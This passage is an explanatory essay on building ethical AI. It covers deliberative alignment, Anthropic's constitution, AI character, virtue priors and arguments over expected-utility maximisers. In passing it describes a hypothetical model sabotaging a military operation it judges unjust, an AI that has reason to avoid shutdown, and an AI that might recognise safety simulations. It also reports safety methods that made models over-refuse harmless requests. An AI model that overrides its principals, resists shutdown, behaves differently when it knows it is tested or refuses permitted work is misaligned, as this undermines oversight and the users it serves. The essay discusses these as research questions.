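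GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and one list that the researchers quote ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest. The model may therefore have become more selfish partly because of its own instructions. Still, the result when groups played ten rounds is consistent with Gauthier's argument. Four copies of o1, a model that reasons before answering, earned an average of 740 points, while four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932. Differences in the two models' training may explain some of the gap.

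*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested models on the trolley problem and found that GPT-4o almost always favoured diverting the trolley under two wordings of the question but often hedged or refused to answer under a third. OpenAI's reasoning models, which were more decisive than GPT-4o but not more utilitarian, favoured diverting it under every wording.

In these studies, reasoning made advice more honest but play less cooperative, and it barely affected most refusals. An engineer therefore can't infer that reasoning will correct a bad disposition. She still has to decide which dispositions to train, including whether to train the agent to consult written rules.

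### Rules to reason over, or judgement

OpenAI has trained models to reason about its rules since 2024, using a method it calls *deliberative alignment*:

1. A model receives a request along with the relevant safety rules, and writes out how the rules apply before it answers.
2. Another model that has the rules scores these examples, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the examples and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall them unprompted.
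4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply with the rules.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in a simple code how to take untraceable payments for an adult website. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people evade the police, and refuses. A model that responded only to the encoded text might have missed what the user was asking.

Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because it worries that training a model to follow a rule can also teach it something unintended. For example, if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person, Claude might learn that it is the sort of thing that puts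 protecting itself ahead of looking after people.

Anthropic also asks Claude to treat many of its responses as policies. Claude usually can't tell who has sent a message, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send it and ask which response would be best for the whole group. To use invented figures, suppose 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. If the answer is worth 1 to each of 999 careful people, and one malicious person will use it to do harm worth −100, the total value of answering is 899 and Claude should answer all of them. If the harm were −1,000,000, it should refuse all of them. An updateless agent makes the same comparison.

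There are a few things that Anthropic wants Claude never to do, such as helping to make weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Claude should refuse even when it can't immediately answer an argument for doing one of them. In this respect, Anthropic has deliberately made Claude something like Parfit's threat-ignorer. It accepts that refusing might turn out to be wrong in some rare case, because it thinks reliability matters more.

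The companies' approaches differ less than they appear to. Claude can also reason before answering, and a model that OpenAI has trained to consult its rules does so out of disposition, without deciding each time whether to consult them.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at helping with harmless ones. This is good evidence that o1 is better at these tasks, but weaker evidence that its reasoning is the cause, since the two models differ in other ways. GPT-OSS-20B is a more direct test because OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, and reasoning made it refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. Ri and colleagues also tried several of other researchers' methods for making models deliberate about safety. Most made the models refuse more and reduced the few signs of real deliberation.

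### Choosing a character

MacAskill, who thinks acts and dispositions should be judged by separate standards, now argues that choosing dispositions for AI is among the most valuable work anyone can do. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define character as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that affects how an agent handles ethically significant situations. An AI that rigidly followed rules would have a character by this definition.

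MacAskill and Davidson argue that AI systems will soon be involved in most important decisions, including some that depend on one official's temperament. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite alert of an American nuclear attack. Protocol required him to report it, but he correctly judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on. They imagine a general who tells an AI to make a new regiment loyal to him alone. If its makers trained it only to obey instructions and the law, it may do as he says, whereas an AI with a different character would refuse and report him.

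MacAskill and Davidson think the main objection is competition: to survive, companies will have to build whatever their customers want, and customers who dislike an AI's scruples will switch products or find ways round them. They reply that competition still leaves companies a lot of choice, since companies with very different cultures succeed today. Some good dispositions would also cost companies almost nothing. Constitutional crises, for example, are so rare that customers won't choose a product by how it behaves in one. The first AI systems people use will also partly shape what they expect from AI.

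Their best reply is that customers don't put pressure on how an AI behaves in crises such as coups, because these hardly ever happen. But that rarity also prevents the AI's makers from checking how it behaves in a real one. They have to rely on simulations, which the AI may recognise as simulations.

MacAskill and Davidson do not want AI to rely on its conscience alone. In one of their scenarios, a highly ethical model decides that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it, so the government replaces it with an obedient model from a competitor. In the better version, the model has a good character but also follows published rules about when it will help the military.

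Others would build AI around virtues more directly. A writer on LessWrong compares four targets for training. An AI that aims at particular outcomes has a reason to seek power to bring them about. One that follows fixed principles is safer but too rigid, since what is fine for one AI to do may be harmful if a million do it. One that obeys its users will help bad users. The writer would instead train for the qualities most people want in politicians, which are integrity, kindness, a sense of duty and the experience to balance them. People agree about virtues more than about outcomes, and virtues allow for context. The main drawback, the writer concedes, is that giving an AI more room for judgement makes it harder to tell whether its training has worked.

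One reader objected that people may not agree about virtues, because they use the same words but apply them differently. Duty, for instance, might be owed to a good cause or a terrible one. Another asked whether anyone would want an AI in charge of air traffic that was unshakably honest and fair but didn't think hard about consequences. This seems unfair to virtue ethicists, since a kind controller would care whether planes crashed. A third said that if engineers could reliably train an AI to be kind in the intended sense, they could probably train it to value the right outcomes. The reply was that people know roughly how to raise virtuous children, and can even train something like virtue into dogs, but nobody knows how to raise a good consequentialist. However, children and dogs start with instincts that an AI may lack.

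The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues, more radically, that rational people don't have goals and rational AI shouldn't have them either. A good mathematician promotes mathematics by doing excellent mathematics, not by bribing journals to print what she believes is true. The essay's slogan for this is "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about kindness in this way tries to spread it by kind means.

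The essay turns the slogan into a decision rule. The agent scores each act on how kind it is and on how much kindness it will lead to in the agent's own future. Both scores have upper limits, and the second limit is lower. For example, the limits might be 10 and 4 in the earlier case of the teacher who could make five pupils kinder by humiliating a sixth.

| | Kindness of the act | Future kindness | Total |
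|---|---|---|---|
| **Teach an ordinary lesson** | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| **Pair up pupils to help each other** | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| **Humiliate the sixth pupil** | 0 | 4 | 4 |

For this example, the second score counts the pupils' kindness as well as the teacher's. The teacher will act slightly less kindly to bring about more kindness later, but she won't humiliate anyone. Even if five million pupils would become kinder, the second score couldn't exceed 4.

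This is an ingenious way to write down what a virtue ethicist might say about the teacher. But the agent still chooses the act with the highest total, so the essay describes something closer to an expected utility maximiser with unusual preferences than to an agent without goals. The limit is also a problem in some cases, because the agent would refuse to do something fairly unkind even to prevent an enormous amount of cruelty. Listing and scoring the acts also takes time that a delivery robot doesn't have.

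The essay also concedes that, while an AI mathematician is presumably doing mathematics when it runs a calculation, it is unclear whether it is still doing mathematics when it takes over the planet to get more computers. The essay suggests that practices like mathematics have natural boundaries that exclude such actions, and that general virtues like care and respect must prevent the harms those boundaries don't. It imagines an AI marriage counsellor on Mars that is devoted to one couple and strips Earth for computing power. An engineer could reasonably want a firm rule against this in addition to the virtues.

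Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, observed that engineers had put little effort into virtuous machines because virtues are hard to state formally. Ghasemi and Crowley's roadmap describes one way round this. The engineer writes down roughly how a virtuous agent would behave, as a set of probabilities called a *virtue prior*, and training penalises the agent for departing from it:

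J(θ) = E[R] − λ × L

E[R] is the expected reward, L is the average squared difference between the agent's probabilities and the prior, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent earns 1 by lying and 0 by telling the truth, and the prior has it telling the truth 90% of the time. If it tells the truth with probability *p*, the training maximises

(1 − p) − λ × (p − 0.9)²

and the best value is p = 0.9 − 1/(2λ). With λ at 1, the agent tells the truth 40% of the time. At 5 it does so 80% of the time, and at 50, 89%. However large λ is, the agent never becomes more honest than the prior. Its honesty also has a price. If lying earned 5 during training instead of 1, an agent with λ at 5 would tell the truth only 40% of the time.

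The penalty resembles the information cost in Ortega and colleagues' model, but here the engineer imposes it on purpose. When researchers tried the method in a simple game with one agent, the agent behaved more virtuously as λ rose. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that choosing a prior for a complicated environment would be difficult. They also wonder whether any method of this kind will end up reducing ethics to a single number again, as this one does.

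They also suggest having agents learn by watching imperfect but decent examples, and giving each virtue its own reward. Another system they sketch first blocks anything forbidden, then decides whether the situation calls for virtue or for calculating the best outcome. Knowing when to switch between the two is difficult, as it was between Hare's critical and intuitive levels of moral thinking.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose to test virtue by changing an agent's incentives or partners and seeing whether its good behaviour lasts. This resembles the outcome-devaluation test, except that they would call a response that persists a virtue instead of a habit. Their test therefore can't distinguish an honest agent from one that is merely inflexible. To tell them apart, an engineer would also have to change something that ought to affect the agent's behaviour, such as whether the person at the door is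 looking for someone to murder.

### Whether advanced agents would become maximisers anyway

These efforts might not last. If enough training turned any capable agent into an expected utility maximiser, it might keep its virtues only while they served its goals. An argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and from Yudkowsky suggests that this will happen, and Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs it. (He is not the Bales who wrote about act utilitarianism in 1971.)

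1. Anyone can exploit an agent whose preferences break certain axioms, by offering it trades that are sure to leave it worse off.
2. Advanced AI won't be exploitable in this way, because its developers will work hard to make it competent.
3. An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. Therefore advanced AI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

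Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. If it starts with an apple and pays a penny each time it swaps for something it prefers, after three swaps it has an apple again and is three pence poorer.

Bales accepts the mathematics in the third step but rejects the first two steps. One of the axioms, continuity, implies that an agent who prefers a middling result to a terrible one will risk the terrible one for something better if the risk is small enough. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a catastrophe, however tiny. That may be unwise, but nobody can exploit it to guarantee the agent a loss. A designer might even want an agent to be this inflexible about a few things, as Anthropic does.

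Bales objects to the second step by pointing out that successful organisations are often exploitable. When three directors vote, one majority can prefer plan X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Companies keep voting this way despite fierce competition, so the weakness can't harm them much. Being exploitable matters only if somebody takes advantage of it, and a swindler has easier methods, such as lying, which can work even on an agent whose preferences are perfectly consistent. Consistency also takes computing power, and developers might do better to work on teaching the AI to spot lies.

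Bales adds that the conclusion would be uninformative even if true, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The fruit trader is consistent if it most wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. The same problem arose for the as-if reading of decision theory, on which the rat supposedly prefers pressing the lever.

People who expect maximisers also have more modest versions of the argument. Yudkowsky argues in part that a sufficiently advanced agent will look consistent to people, because training will have removed any inconsistency that people could find and exploit. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues that the risk of exploitation pushes agents towards pursuing goals consistently but doesn't guarantee that they will do so. Bales largely accepts claims like these. He expects advanced AI to come closer to maximising expected utility than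 it otherwise would, especially in situations that it meets often or where somebody might take advantage of it.

Specifying what the agent wants can answer the charge of emptiness. If an AI values every game of chess it wins, anywhere and at any time, it has reason to acquire computers and to avoid being switched off. That prediction has content, but it comes from the goal, and the axioms don't imply that an AI will have such a goal. They also don't rule out an agent whose preferences are about its own conduct. An AI that cares most about not lying today could satisfy every axiom, so the argument doesn't show that training an AI's character is futile.

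The engineer's robot may respond to bicycles exactly as an expected utility maximiser would, because it encountered so many of them in training. She can't infer from this that it calculates anything, or that it will respond equally well to a hazard it has never encountered.
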